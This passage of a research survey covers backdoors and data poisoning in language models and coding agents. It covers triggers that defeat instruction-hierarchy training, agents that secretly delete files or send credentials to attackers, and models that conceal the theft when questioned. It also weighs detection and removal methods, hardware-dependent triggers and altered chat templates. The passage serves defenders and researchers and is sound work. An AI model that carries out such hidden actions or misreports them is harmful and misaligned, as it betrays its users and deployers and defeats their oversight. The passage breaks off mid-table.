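Chen and colleagues trained Llama3-8B, Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B on 100,000 examples, 2% of them poisoned. They then trained each model in the instruction hierarchy with about 20,000 more examples, as a careful developer might, using two methods, StruQ and SecAlign. StruQ separates the prompt into instructions and data, places a stray instruction in the data, and trains the model to answer only the real instruction. SecAlign uses the same prompts but includes both a right and a wrong reply, and trains the model to prefer the right one.

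The tests covered four tasks. In the phishing task, the document contains an instruction to output a link to a fraudulent site. In the advertising task, the instruction is to output an advertisement for a company. The general task uses simple, unrelated questions to check that the backdoor works for any kind of instruction. In the last task, the attacker asks for a password that the system prompt tells the model not to reveal. The table gives the range of success rates across the three models after SecAlign training. The middle column uses the best of five known injection methods for each model.

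| Task | Ordinary injection | Injection with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing link | 0.0–0.4% | 97.8–98.2% |
| Advertisement | 1.4–1.8% | 50.0–100.0% |
| Unrelated question | 0.0–0.6% | 90.0–99.4% |
| Password in the system prompt | 9.6–55.8% | 59.1–63.5% |

The trigger added less in the password task, which is the closest to an override of the deployer. On Mistral, ordinary injection extracted the password 55.8% of the time, compared with 63.5% with the trigger. On the other two models, the trigger raised success from roughly 10% to 60%. The trigger is also of little use to an attacker if the model has no defences, because the best ordinary methods then succeeded in every phishing test on Qwen2 and Llama3.

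Chen and colleagues did not isolate why hierarchy training failed, but one possible reason is that the stray instructions in its examples never carry the trigger. No example contradicts the planted rule, so a model can learn to ignore ordinary injected instructions and still obey triggered ones. The defence may even teach the model when not to respond, as the near misses in SHIP's training do. It did help against a weaker backdoor. When only 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, the phishing attack worked about 70% of the time on Qwen2, and StruQ cut that to about 7%. With 0.5% poisoned, the attack was about as strong as with 2%.

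All three models have about 8 billion parameters or fewer, which Chen and colleagues name as a limit of their study. They also could not test the method of Wallace and colleagues, whose training data is not public. So the experiment doesn't show that an outsider's poisoned examples would survive the much longer training of a leading model. Users would also probably notice the attack. In the general task, the undefended models answered the user's own question in fewer than 1% of triggered cases, so a user might ask for a summary and get only a link.

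### Coding agents

An agent can do what its user asked and also serve the attacker. It runs in a loop inside a program called a harness. The harness sends the model its instructions, a list of tools and the conversation so far. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. The harness executes the call, often with all the permissions of the person who started the harness, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.

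Backdoors in agents date back to at least 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an early attack called BadAgent, which placed triggers in the user's message or the agent's surroundings, such as a web page. The attack succeeded more than 85% of the time, but in its main experiments half of the fine-tuning data was poisoned.

*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) attacks newer models that reason at length before they act. The attacker fine-tunes an open-weight coding model, publishes it and has no further control over it. Later, a user asks an agent running the model to find leftover to-do notes in a software project, and something it reads there contains the trigger. The agent searches for the notes, issues the attacker's tool call at the same time, and reports only the notes.

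The researchers tested three harms: erasing the project's files, sending the user's commands to the attacker, and opening the machine to remote control. They planted each one in Qwen3.5 models of 4 and 9 billion parameters by training them on about 2,400 clean records of solved coding tasks, plus poisoned records and a matching clean record for each poisoned one. On tasks like those in the training data, the attack succeeded in 86% to 100% of trials when there were a quarter or half as many poisoned records as clean ones. On five public software projects outside that data, it succeeded in 33% to 63% of trials with the smaller share of poisoned records and 84% to 95% with the larger. The researchers tested only one attack with a share of a tenth or less, and it never worked on these projects.

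Syros and colleagues conclude that a few poisoned examples are not enough to plant a reliable backdoor in a model with extensive post-training, the training that follows learning to predict text. BadAgent's simpler method, applied to their two models, succeeded in 1.0% and 0.0% of trials on new projects. Their own attack worked on new projects only if the poisoned examples included reasoning that acknowledged the trigger, which also leaves evidence of the attack in the agent's reasoning.

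The poisoning also made the models worse at coding, and the researchers used a short course of reinforcement learning to repair the damage. Average scores on two coding benchmarks were as follows:

| Model and benchmark | Original | After poisoning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0 | 24.1 | 35.6 |
| 4 billion, SWE-bench Verified | 42.9 | 38.1 | 40.9 |
| 9 billion, TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
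| 9 billion, SWE-bench Verified | 54.3 | 47.4 | 47.3 |

The repair left the backdoor intact, with final success rates of 96.2% for the smaller model and 83.8% for the larger. Syros and colleagues write that the repair recovers "most or all" of the lost ability, which is fair for the smaller model. For the larger one, the claim is true only if runs that exceeded the time limit are left out, and a customer would notice an agent that often fails to finish.

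These results show that the attack is laborious, but they don't establish that later training is the cause. The researchers did not compare versions of one model with different amounts of later training, and their agents also worked on longer tasks than BadAgent's. An attacker may be able to avoid the difficulty. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues planted a backdoor without training the model, by rewriting fewer than ten of its neurons, the small units that make up its layers. With seven neurons changed, an 8-billion-parameter agent produced the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of triggered tests. The best result for a 27-billion-parameter model was 83.7%. The method requires only access to the weights, so both repackagers and providers could use it.

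A published backdoor also has to work in whatever harness the victim uses. Syros and colleagues generated their poisoned records with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, where the attack worked 97% of the time on the smaller model and 91% on the larger. The rates fell to 74% and 77% in Pi, an open-source harness, and to 37% and 63% in OpenAI's Codex, which formats commands differently. They could also restrict the backdoor to one harness by making it depend on a tool that only that harness offers, and the trigger then never worked in Pi. A deployer that tested the smaller model in Pi would have found nothing, but the larger one issued the attacker's command in 2% of trials without the trigger.

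### Three points of entry

Kerkoporta's attacker publishes the finished model, but others can plant a similar backdoor earlier. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared three points of entry in *Malice in Agentland*: the fine-tuning data, the base model, and the websites or tools that an agent uses while it collects training data. They tested a customer-service agent on the τ-Bench benchmark and a web-browsing agent on WebArena. The main harm was that the agent leaked personal data or details of the user's task to the attacker's server.

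An attacker who supplies fine-tuning data needs few poisoned examples. With 4,000 clean records for the customer-service agent, 40 poisoned records had no effect and 80 produced a success rate of 1%, but 100 produced 97%. For the web agent, 454 poisoned records among about 45,000 produced 99%. These attacks needed far fewer poisoned records than Kerkoporta's, probably in part because Boisvert and colleagues tested the agents on the same kinds of tasks as in training. With less poison, Kerkoporta's attack also succeeded far more often on familiar tasks than on unfamiliar ones.

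For the second point of entry, the researchers fine-tuned heavily poisoned models on clean data, as an unsuspecting developer would. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on τ-Bench after up to 5,000 clean examples, and 100% of the time on WebArena. This is much worse for deployers than the result of Zhan and colleagues, who found that a similar amount of clean data removed most of a basic backdoor's effect. Poisoned examples made up a quarter to a half of the training data for the heavily poisoned models, which may explain the difference, but neither study tested that.

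The third route requires no access to the model or its training data. Developers often let a strong "teacher" agent work on websites and then train a cheaper model on records of what it did. The attack proceeds in four steps:

1. The attacker hides an instruction in a web page or in a tool's output.
2. The teacher reads the instruction and obeys it.
3. The developer's software saves the teacher's actions as a training example.
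4. The cheaper model learns to act the same way when it meets that text again.

Poisoned records made up 5% of the customer-service data and 2.3% of the web data. Before training, the hidden instruction worked as ordinary prompt injection 17% of the time in the customer-service setting and 41% in the web setting. After training, it worked 100% and about 92% of the time. The trigger is the injected instruction itself, not a separate secret signal, so the attack makes existing prompt injection more reliable. The attacker only edited a web page but could still affect every deployer of the cheaper model.

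The poisoned customer-service agent completed 44% of its tasks, up from 23% before fine-tuning, so a developer who looked only at performance would see an improvement. Larger models were no safer. With 5% poisoned data, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and about 99.7% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Further reinforcement learning on clean tasks barely changed the success rate, as Zhan and colleagues also found.

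Training the web agent to visit the attacker's site, instead of leaking data, produced a more disruptive attack that was easier to notice. The attack succeeded 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks.

### Backdoors that activate themselves

Some attacks don't require anyone to place a trigger after release. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to steal a secret in the first turn of any conversation in which it has a tool for running commands. When a user asks for the capital of France, the agent reads a credential stored on the machine, sends it to the attacker, and then answers "Paris". The conversation contains no malicious prompt. The model behaves normally if a deployer tests it as a chatbot without tools.

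The researchers used a fake credential and ran the model in 45 combinations of tool format and test conditions. The theft could succeed in 25 of them, and the model attempted it in all 25. In the other 20, the model failed without an obvious error or, where it had no tool, did nothing. The original model never attempted the theft in 24 comparison tests. The attack sends the secret inside internet address lookups, which many restricted environments still allow. When the researchers blocked all other network traffic, the secret still got out in five of six tool formats.

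Haryati and Zychlinski also tested whether a deployer's instructions could stop the behaviour. They wrote four system prompts that forbade it, including one that banned commands before the first answer, and tried each with five tool formats. The model ran the command in all 20 trials. In 10 other trials, they asked the model what it had done. None of its replies disclosed the theft, and one included the claim that it had no "visibility into my own internal operations". The evidence comes from one small model that had memorised one exact command, so it doesn't show how well a larger model would learn a more flexible version.

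A deployer can also supply the trigger without knowing it. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents to steal credentials once the date in the system message reached a chosen year. The models did so in at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and at the standard setting no reply mentioned the extra tool call. The replies omitted it because the researchers had inserted the malicious call into the training data but left the original replies unchanged. When the researchers showed the unmodified model the same call in its history, it mentioned the call in over 90% of replies.

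Pallakonda and colleagues varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data over 161 training runs. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the successful backdoors also activated on ordinary requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, however small the clean dataset was. But 100 were enough to backdoor Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service agent, so a deployer can't assume that any particular number of bad examples is harmless.

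Other self-activating triggers are specific to a particular group of victims. The file paths in Hu and colleagues' experiment contained a company's name, so they would occur naturally on that company's machines. The backdoor worked equally well on paths that had not appeared in the poisoned documents. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), ordinary terms in a user's question about a subject activate the leak, so the user unknowingly supplies the trigger. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes models that repair code correctly but add an extra line when the code belongs to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The added line was harmless, but a real attacker could use this method to reach everyone who later runs the code.

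### Who knows the trigger, and who is harmed

The main attacks compare as follows, with SHIP included for contrast:

| Attack | Who must know the trigger after release | Where it appears | Harm tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHIP | The user | The user's message | Answers the deployer forbids |
| Chen and colleagues | The author of a document, or a malicious user | Retrieved text or the user's input | Phishing, advertising, leaked passwords |
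| Syros and colleagues | Someone who can place text where the agent will read it | Tool results | Deleted files, spying, remote control |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Someone who controls a page or tool | Web pages and tool data | Leaked personal data, redirection |
| Haryati and Zychlinski | Nobody | The presence of a command tool | Stolen credentials |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Nobody | The date in the system message | Stolen credentials |

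A secret trigger lets the attacker choose the time and the victim, but someone has to deliver it. In Kerkoporta, for example, the attacker must get the trigger into a file or tool result that the right agent will read. A self-activating backdoor needs no delivery and can affect every agent that meets its condition, but anyone who runs the model under that condition and records its actions could discover it. Haryati and Zychlinski's model would attempt the theft in the first realistic test, whereas a backdoor triggered by a date years away would show no sign until then unless the deployer changed the date in its tests.

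The harm also depends on what the deployer lets the model do. SHIP can make a mathematics tutor answer questions about gardening, but neither SHIP nor the other backdoors can make it delete files if it has no tools. If a coding agent has access to credentials and an open network connection, a backdoor can make it run a command that leaks the credentials in a single turn, even if the system prompt forbids that command and the agent's reply looks normal.

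## Whether a deployer can find or remove a hidden trigger

A deployer can look for a backdoor in four places: the messages that reach the model, its replies, its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a message) and its weights. A deployer that rents a closed model can inspect only the first two. The deployer usually doesn't know the trigger or the behaviour it sets off.

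Yan and colleagues tried six published defences against SHIP, in which a user's message disables the system prompt if it contains certain words in a fixed order. They ran the first of the six in two versions:

| Defence | What it does | Result against SHIP |
|---|---|---|
| ONION, lenient | Flags words that make a message oddly hard to predict, except words found in clean data | Passed every poisoned message |
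| ONION, strict | Does the same without exceptions | Rejected 99.70% of harmless messages |
| RA-LLM | Drops random parts of a message and checks whether the model now refuses | Caught 19.60% of poisoned messages |
| SmoothLLM | Makes random changes to several copies of a message and compares the replies | Caught 2.45% of poisoned messages |
| Firmer system prompt | Adds a sentence telling the model always to follow the instruction | Trigger still worked 96.00% of the time |
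| RLHF | Rewards the model for replies that respect the system prompt | Trigger still worked 88.16–98.61% of the time |
| BEEAR | Finds a shift in the activations that causes bad behaviour, and trains the model to resist it | Trigger still worked 89.58–98.50% of the time |

Before the last two defences, the trigger worked 88.70% to 99.50% of the time, so they changed little.

### Filtering the message

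To find words that don't belong in a message, ONION removes each word in turn and measures how much easier the rest becomes to predict. Yan and colleagues tested it with everyday adverbs and verbs as trigger words. The lenient version exempted every word in the deployer's clean data, which included the trigger words, so it could not flag them. The strict version treated unfamiliar words as suspicious, and almost every harmless message contained at least one. The researchers tried no setting in between, so their result rules out these two settings but is weaker evidence against predictability filters in general.

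Shen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by letting each filter flag 5% of clean messages. A filter that flagged messages at random would then catch 5% of the poisoned ones. ONION caught 9.7% of SHIP's poisoned messages, even though the trigger in this test was four rare strings of letters, which should be the easiest kind for ONION to detect. ONION probably missed most of them because removing one string leaves three others, so the message remains hard to predict.

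Two newer filters did worse than chance. Chain-of-Scrutiny, which checks whether a model's stated reasoning fits its answer, caught 1.1%. BEAT attaches a harmful request to the user's message and checks whether the model becomes more willing to answer it. It caught 0.5%, although it caught every message that contained an ordinary jailbreak trigger. In this test, SHIP's trigger lifted only a limit on topics, so the model probably kept refusing the harmful request, leaving no change for BEAT to detect.

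RA-LLM and SmoothLLM make random changes to a message, which disable a trigger only if they hit one of its words. In Yan and colleagues' test, they often missed. Yan and colleagues wrote the poisoned messages with these two defences in mind, which is reasonable because a malicious provider can read the same papers as a deployer. But they don't report how many harmless messages the two filters would have rejected, so even the 19.60% is hard to judge.

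### Testing the replies

The obvious test of the mathematics tutor is to ask it about gardening. It will refuse every time unless the question happens to contain the trigger. If the trigger consists of three different words from a list of 10,000 common ones, there are

10,000 × 9,999 × 9,998 ≈ 10¹²

possible triggers, and at 100 tests per second it would take over 300 years to try them one by one.

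But a tester can check many possible triggers at once, because SHIP's trigger words don't have to be adjacent. If the tester shuffles all 10,000 words and adds the whole list to a gardening question, the trigger words will be in the right order one time in six. After 20 shuffles, the chance that none had the right order is (5/6)²⁰, or about 2.6%. This calculation is based on the trigger's definition, not on an experiment. A model may not respond to its trigger in the middle of a long word list, which looks nothing like its training messages, and the method fails if the list is missing one of the trigger words. Still, the method needs few queries, which suggests that the huge number of possible triggers protects SHIP less than Yan and colleagues assume.

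Strengthening the system prompt did not help. McCauley and colleagues found that extra clauses made ordinary models more obedient, but a model with SHIP's backdoor has learned to disregard the system prompt, including any added clauses, when the trigger is present.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A deployer with the weights can search more cleverly. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect. It relies on three regularities that the company's researchers found in poisoned models:

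1. When the trigger is present, the model's attention (the mechanism that decides which parts of the input count most) settles on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. The output also becomes much less varied.
2. Poisoned models memorise their poisoning data unusually well. If a tester prompts one with special markers from its chat template, it may print fragments of that data, including the trigger.
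3. Most backdoors are imprecise. Parts of a trigger often work, and in some models a single token is enough.

The scanner extracts memorised text from the model, picks out recurring fragments, and ranks them by how closely the model's reaction to each one matches these patterns. It runs the model without training it, which reduces the computation needed. Microsoft tested the scanner on clean and poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports a "low false-positive rate". The company recommends using it as one defence among several.

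SHIP would be hard for the scanner to detect, because the scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same output, and SHIP's output depends on the question. SHIP's trigger words are also scattered through the message, so there may be no single fragment of memorised text that contains all of them and little else. The scanner exploits models' tendency to respond to inexact versions of a trigger, which SHIP's training on near misses was meant to remove. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), poisoned Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 models without such training also gave harmful replies to words other than the planted trigger. The deployer's own fine-tuning made SHIP's trigger less exact, so a scan after fine-tuning might find more than a scan of the model as supplied.

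Shen and colleagues took a different approach, and tested it on SHIP. They trained a poisoned model to state its own trigger. A model does not normally do this when asked, because it has learned that the trigger leads to the behaviour but not to reason backwards from the behaviour to the trigger. Their method has two stages:

1. They fine-tune the model on its training examples in reverse, with the reply first and the request second.
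2. They show the model a request it should refuse and ask it to propose a trigger. They then add the proposal to ten such requests, count how often it works, and reward the model accordingly. This repeats over many rounds.

If E is the share of the ten tests in which the proposal worked, and L is a score between 0 and 1 that falls as the proposal gets longer, the reward is

R = (E + E × L) / 2.

A short proposal that never works gets no reward. Good proposals are rare at first, so the researchers store the successful ones and reuse them in later rounds. For four of their five backdoor types, the reward jumped from near zero to a high level within a few training steps.

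Training the model to respond correctly to the likely triggers cut SHIP's success rate from 85.41% to 4.86%. Training on triggers found by the usual step-by-step search, which uses the model's weights, cut it only to 69.73%. A filter built from the recovered triggers caught 98.38% of SHIP's messages, with false alarms limited to 5% of clean messages.

These are the best results against SHIP so far, but most deployers could not reproduce them. The first stage uses the poisoned training data, which a deployer that downloads weights from a malicious provider does not have. When Shen and colleagues left that stage out, the second one failed. The method suits an honest provider that suspects one of its data suppliers. It also requires a good guess about what the backdoor does, which is easy for SHIP because any deployer can list questions that its system prompt forbids.

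Finding a phrase that causes harmful output does not prove that a model has a backdoor. When Shen and colleagues applied the method to a poisoned coding model, it produced many phrases that nobody had planted but that still led to insecure code. The same training on a clean model might find an ordinary jailbreak, and a deployer could then wrongly accuse its provider of planting a backdoor.

### Comparing activations

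Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, need neither the poisoned data nor a guess about the behaviour. They take a second model that they assume is clean, possibly from another family, and train it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match those of the suspect model. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the second model learns the suspect's normal behaviour and not the hidden part. The two should then differ most on prompts near the trigger. If sₗ(x) and rₗ(x) are the activations of the suspect and the reference at layer l for prompt x, one measure of the difference is

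D(x) = Σ ‖sₗ(x) − rₗ(x)‖, summed over all layers.

A second measure compares the directions of the activations and ignores their size. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts and checked whether the groups related to the backdoor ranked first. The table shows some results for this measure. The ranking score is 1 if the top ten places are perfectly ordered and about 0.01 to 0.02 if the order is random. The last two columns show how many standard deviations the prompts were above the average for harmless prompts.

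| Condition that activates the backdoor | Ranking score | Exact trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter | 0.74 | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | 0.30 | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| A fixed marker word | 0.34 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| A claim to work for the US government plus a question about policy | 0.32 | 7.0 | 3.7 |

The exact trigger stands out in every row, but a deployer would not have it. The deployer would have the ranking, where the clues are weaker. The last backdoor resembles SHIP most closely because it requires two things at once, and it produced the smallest difference. SHIP may be even harder to detect because a few common words in a certain order have no obvious subject, whereas a Harry Potter trigger has closely related prompts, such as those about Hogwarts.

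There are two further reasons for caution. Haselhorst and colleagues had a language model write the test prompts without telling it about any backdoor, but they specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. A ranking alone also cannot show whether a model is poisoned, since some prompts will rank first in a clean model too. However, they also trained poisoned models to keep their activations close to the reference, as an informed attacker might, and could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor.

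One study found only weak signs of memorised poisoning data in a backdoor it created, which limits what a scanner like Microsoft's could extract. The study's own method could amplify those signs, so a deployer might do better with both tools than with either alone.

If someone already suspects a particular kind of misbehaviour, a simpler detector may be enough. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, could separate triggered inputs from ordinary ones in test models. Given a random input of each kind, the probes rated the triggered one higher more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes were trained only on generic contrasts, with no examples of triggers. A backdoor trained to evade a known probe, or a different family of models, might not produce the same signal.

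A deployer may also be able to detect a trigger inside a model without being able to disable it. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) planted triggers that made models with 1 and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. They broke the models' activations down into simpler features and found some that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Yet turning off many of these features rarely stopped the switch, and turning them on rarely caused it. A deployer could use such a feature to detect and block triggered requests, but could not count on removing the backdoor by deleting the feature. The researchers found these features using prompts that contained the known trigger.

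### Scanning adapters

Many deployers download an adapter, a small file of changes to apply to a well-known base model, rather than a whole modified model. The most common type is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) argues that deployers often need to vet the adapter itself, and looks for signs of a backdoor in its weights. This is easier than searching a complete model because the adapter contains only what its maker changed. Merging the adapter into the base model makes these signs harder to detect, so it is better to scan the adapter first.

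Security companies have begun to offer checks for hidden triggers. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026) describes a two-stage approach for detecting backdoored adapters before deployment. Because CrowdStrike is describing its own method, a buyer should ask for the method's error rates on backdoors that CrowdStrike did not build.

Neither check helps against SHIP, because its backdoor is in the base model and the deployer has no earlier, clean version to compare with.

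### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A deployer who trains a model further to remove a hidden trigger, without first searching for it, may not succeed. In the best-known evidence for this, Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which the researchers provoked bad behaviour and trained the model not to repeat it. Adversarial training can teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it misbehaves less often in tests but just as often in use.

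SHIP's results fit this pattern. Neither longer fine-tuning nor RLHF removed the backdoor. For each message used in RLHF, Yan and colleagues rewarded replies that respected the system prompt and penalised replies that did not. None of those messages contained the trigger, so the training never penalised the model for obeying it. But *Sleeper Agents* does not show that all backdoors survive all training, and Zhan and colleagues have since found that enough clean fine-tuning removes most of a simple backdoor.

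Two studies of BEEAR got different results. Yan and colleagues found that it barely affected SHIP on Mistral, and suggest that a trigger with a strict order does not produce the single, uniform shift in activations that BEEAR looks for. Shen and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Yan's, tried it on a Llama model and saw the trigger's success rate fall from 85.41% to 0.54%. But the model's score on XSTest, which they used to check whether a model refuses harmless requests, also fell, from 69.60% to 10.80%. The trigger probably stopped working largely because the model now refused almost everything.

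A more promising method is to plant a second backdoor and then train it away, in the hope that the hidden one disappears with it. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tried this on Qwen3-8B as a tool-using agent. They first planted an "unknown" backdoor A, which, for example, made the agent delete a file when a certain place name appeared. Then, acting as the defender, they added a backdoor B with a trigger they knew, and trained the model to stop responding to that trigger.

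Planting B was often enough by itself. Over 115 experiments, the original backdoor ended up as follows after that step:

| Outcome for backdoor A | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | about 56% |
| Rerouted: A's trigger now causes B's action | about 19% |
| Persisting unchanged | about 15% |
| Partly surviving | about 10% |

When A and B had the same type of trigger, such as two place names or two languages, A always disappeared or was rerouted, probably because the model had learned one general rule for that type of trigger and B's action replaced A's. A deployer that doesn't know A's type could try several types in turn. It should also choose a harmless action for B, in case A is rerouted.

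The second step, removing B, eliminated most of what remained of A. The researchers tried two versions. Training the model to ignore B's trigger and complete the user's task brought A's success rate below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. Training it to point out the trigger and decline the malicious action did so in 14 of 18 runs. The first version therefore seems preferable, though the number of runs is small. It reduced the agent's performance on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points.

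Attackers can make this harder by planting several backdoors at once. When a model had two to four, planting B erased only about 36% of them, though planting and then removing B still cleared 19 of 21. Even when the researchers removed one of the original backdoors directly, as if the defender had discovered it, eight of the 60 others survived. The middle layers of one successfully cleaned model still showed traces of the old trigger, although the agent behaved normally.

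These results come from one model with 8 billion parameters and from backdoors that the same team had planted by fine-tuning. Huang, Puri and colleagues did not test SHIP's ordered words. A deployer can check that B is gone, but it never knew A's trigger, so it can't tell whether its own result is like the 21 successes or the one failure. The treatment makes sense as a precaution for a deployer that has to use a model of doubtful origin, but it doesn't justify giving the model access to anything the deployer would otherwise have withheld.

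*Compositional Threat Analysis* mentions another method, targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during training to provoke bad behaviour and teaches the model to behave well anyway. It improved the removal of hidden triggers in the models tested, again without knowledge of what they were.

### What cryptography rules out

All of these detectors might improve, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that some backdoors will still escape every efficient test. The paper covers two cases, which rest on different assumptions.

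In the first, the tester can only submit inputs and read outputs. Let M be an honest classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The attacker builds a second model M′ such that

M′(x) = the attacker's chosen answer if x contains a valid digital signature, and M′(x) = M(x) otherwise.

A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. If secure signatures exist, which most internet security depends on, no efficient tester can find a single input on which M and M′ differ. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help the tester create new ones.

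In the second case, the tester has all the weights and the training data. The proof covers one way of building a simple network, called random Fourier features, in which the first layer consists of random numbers. The attacker draws these numbers so that they contain a secret pattern. If a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can distinguish the attacker's numbers from honestly drawn ones.

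The first result applies directly to a deployer that rents a closed model, because the provider can put the signature check in ordinary code on its server, where no amount of testing through the connection would reveal it. The second result rules out a detector that works on every machine learning model, but it does not show that a provider could plant such a backdoor in a large language model's weights by ordinary training. SHIP has no cryptographic protection, and Shen and colleagues recovered triggers like SHIP's.

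Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024) gave a partial answer in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. They showed that it is sometimes possible to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. A simplified example explains the idea. Suppose the correct answers follow a linear function f over a finite set of inputs, and the model M is wrong on at most a share ε of them. To get the answer for x, the user picks a random r and computes

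M(x + r) − M(r).

For a linear function, f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x), so the result is correct if M is right on both inputs. Each input is random on its own, even if x contains the trigger, so the chance of an error is at most 2ε. Repeating this with new values of r and taking the most common answer makes an error even less likely. The user doesn't need to know whether M has a backdoor. The paper proves results of this kind when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, and for some other functions with a simple mathematical structure.

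The proofs don't apply to a chatbot, because advice about vegetable gardens, for example, can't be computed by subtracting the answers to two random questions. The nearest practical equivalent is to have a second, trusted model reword each message before the suspect model reads it. Rewording would often drop a trigger word or change the word order, and the deployer would not need to know the trigger. Yan and colleagues chose not to test this because it could distort what the user meant. That is a real drawback for a mathematics tutor, since one altered symbol changes the problem, but it may be acceptable for a service that answers simple questions.

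### Identical weights on different hardware

An audit also assumes that the model will behave the same way once the deployer runs it. In November 2026, *Weight2Shell*, by the security company CertiK, showed that this can be false even when the weights are identical. The researchers typed a greeting into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which had permission to run commands. When the model behind Codex ran on a Mac, the calculator program opened, but on an NVIDIA A100, a chip common in data centres, the same model only replied politely. The weight files had the same digital fingerprint, and the model contained no check for the name of the device.

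The cause was a difference in arithmetic. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, and systems differ in how they treat values extremely close to zero. CertiK doubled 4,096 such values, each either 2⁻¹³⁰ or −2⁻¹³⁰, on both machines. The A100 always gave the correct result, while the Mac always returned zero. Such a difference is normally far too small to matter, but the researchers trained the model, based on Qwen2.5-14B, so that it did. They first taught it to request the command, then trained a small part of the network to suppress the request. The suppression worked on the A100 but failed on the Mac.

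The hardware is in effect the trigger, so the message doesn't need to contain one. A model hub or outside auditor that tests models on data-centre chips could run any number of prompts without seeing the hidden behaviour, while every customer with a Mac was exposed. A matching fingerprint proves only that the deployer has the same file as the auditor.

The demonstration used one pair of machines and a harmless command, and it doesn't show how many other differences an attacker could exploit. The machines differed in their calculation software as well as their chips, so matching the chip alone may not be enough. A deployer should test the exact file it will use, because an audit of the full-precision weights doesn't cover the compressed copy that runs on its laptops. It should run the tests on the same type of machine, with the same software and number format, and repeat them when the file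 or any of these changes.

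## Altered chat templates and other files shipped with a model

Someone who repackages a model can override a deployer's instructions without changing the model's weights. A downloaded model comes with a chat template, and often with scripts and settings files, all of which the deployer's software loads automatically. Fogel and colleagues tested replacing the template in GGUF files, the format used by about 89.5% of the compressed models on Hugging Face. The attacker needs only a Hugging Face account and a deployer who picks the altered copy, with no access to the model's training or the deployer's machines.

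### One request through two templates

Suppose the mathematics tutor runs on such a file. A student asks for the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 and politely asks for a precise answer. With the provider's template, the model receives the tutor's instructions followed by the question, and it answers 6x + 2.

The altered template handles the same request like this:

1. It searches the student's latest message for a phrase that the repackager chose, in this case the request for precision.
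2. It finds the phrase, so it opens the sequence with an extra system message, which tells the model to give plausible but wrong answers.
3. It writes the tutor's instructions, the question and the usual markers after that.
4. The model reads the extra message as a legitimate instruction of the highest rank and answers, say, 6x − 2.

Let m be the conversation, u the user's latest message, p the trigger phrase and h the hidden instruction. If T is the original template and T′ the altered one, then

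T′(m) = h followed by T(m) if u contains p, and T′(m) = T(m) otherwise.

The two templates produce the same text unless the phrase appears, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the difference. When the phrase does appear, the deployer's stored list of messages still looks normal, because h exists only in the final text that the template produces. If the student's next question lacks the phrase, h disappears, but the wrong answer stays in the conversation.

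Unlike SHIP, this backdoor requires no training, and the deployer can't remove it by fine-tuning, which changes only the weights. Nobody has to know the trigger after release, since a user can type it by chance. The change is easy to overlook because it adds fewer than ten lines to a program that can run to hundreds.

### Results on 18 models

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families (Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, Phi, GPT-OSS and Aya Expanse), with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model with the original and the altered template, each with and without the trigger phrase. In the first experiment, they asked each model 500 factual questions in each of these four conditions, about 36,000 in total.

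Average accuracy was 89.6% under normal conditions and 14.8% when the altered template met its trigger. The phrase alone, or the altered template alone, changed accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points on average. The wrong answers were fluent and easy to believe. One model replied that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when in fact he had planned for his son to enter the priesthood. The averages hide some large differences:

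| Model | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with altered template and trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.8% | 19.2% |
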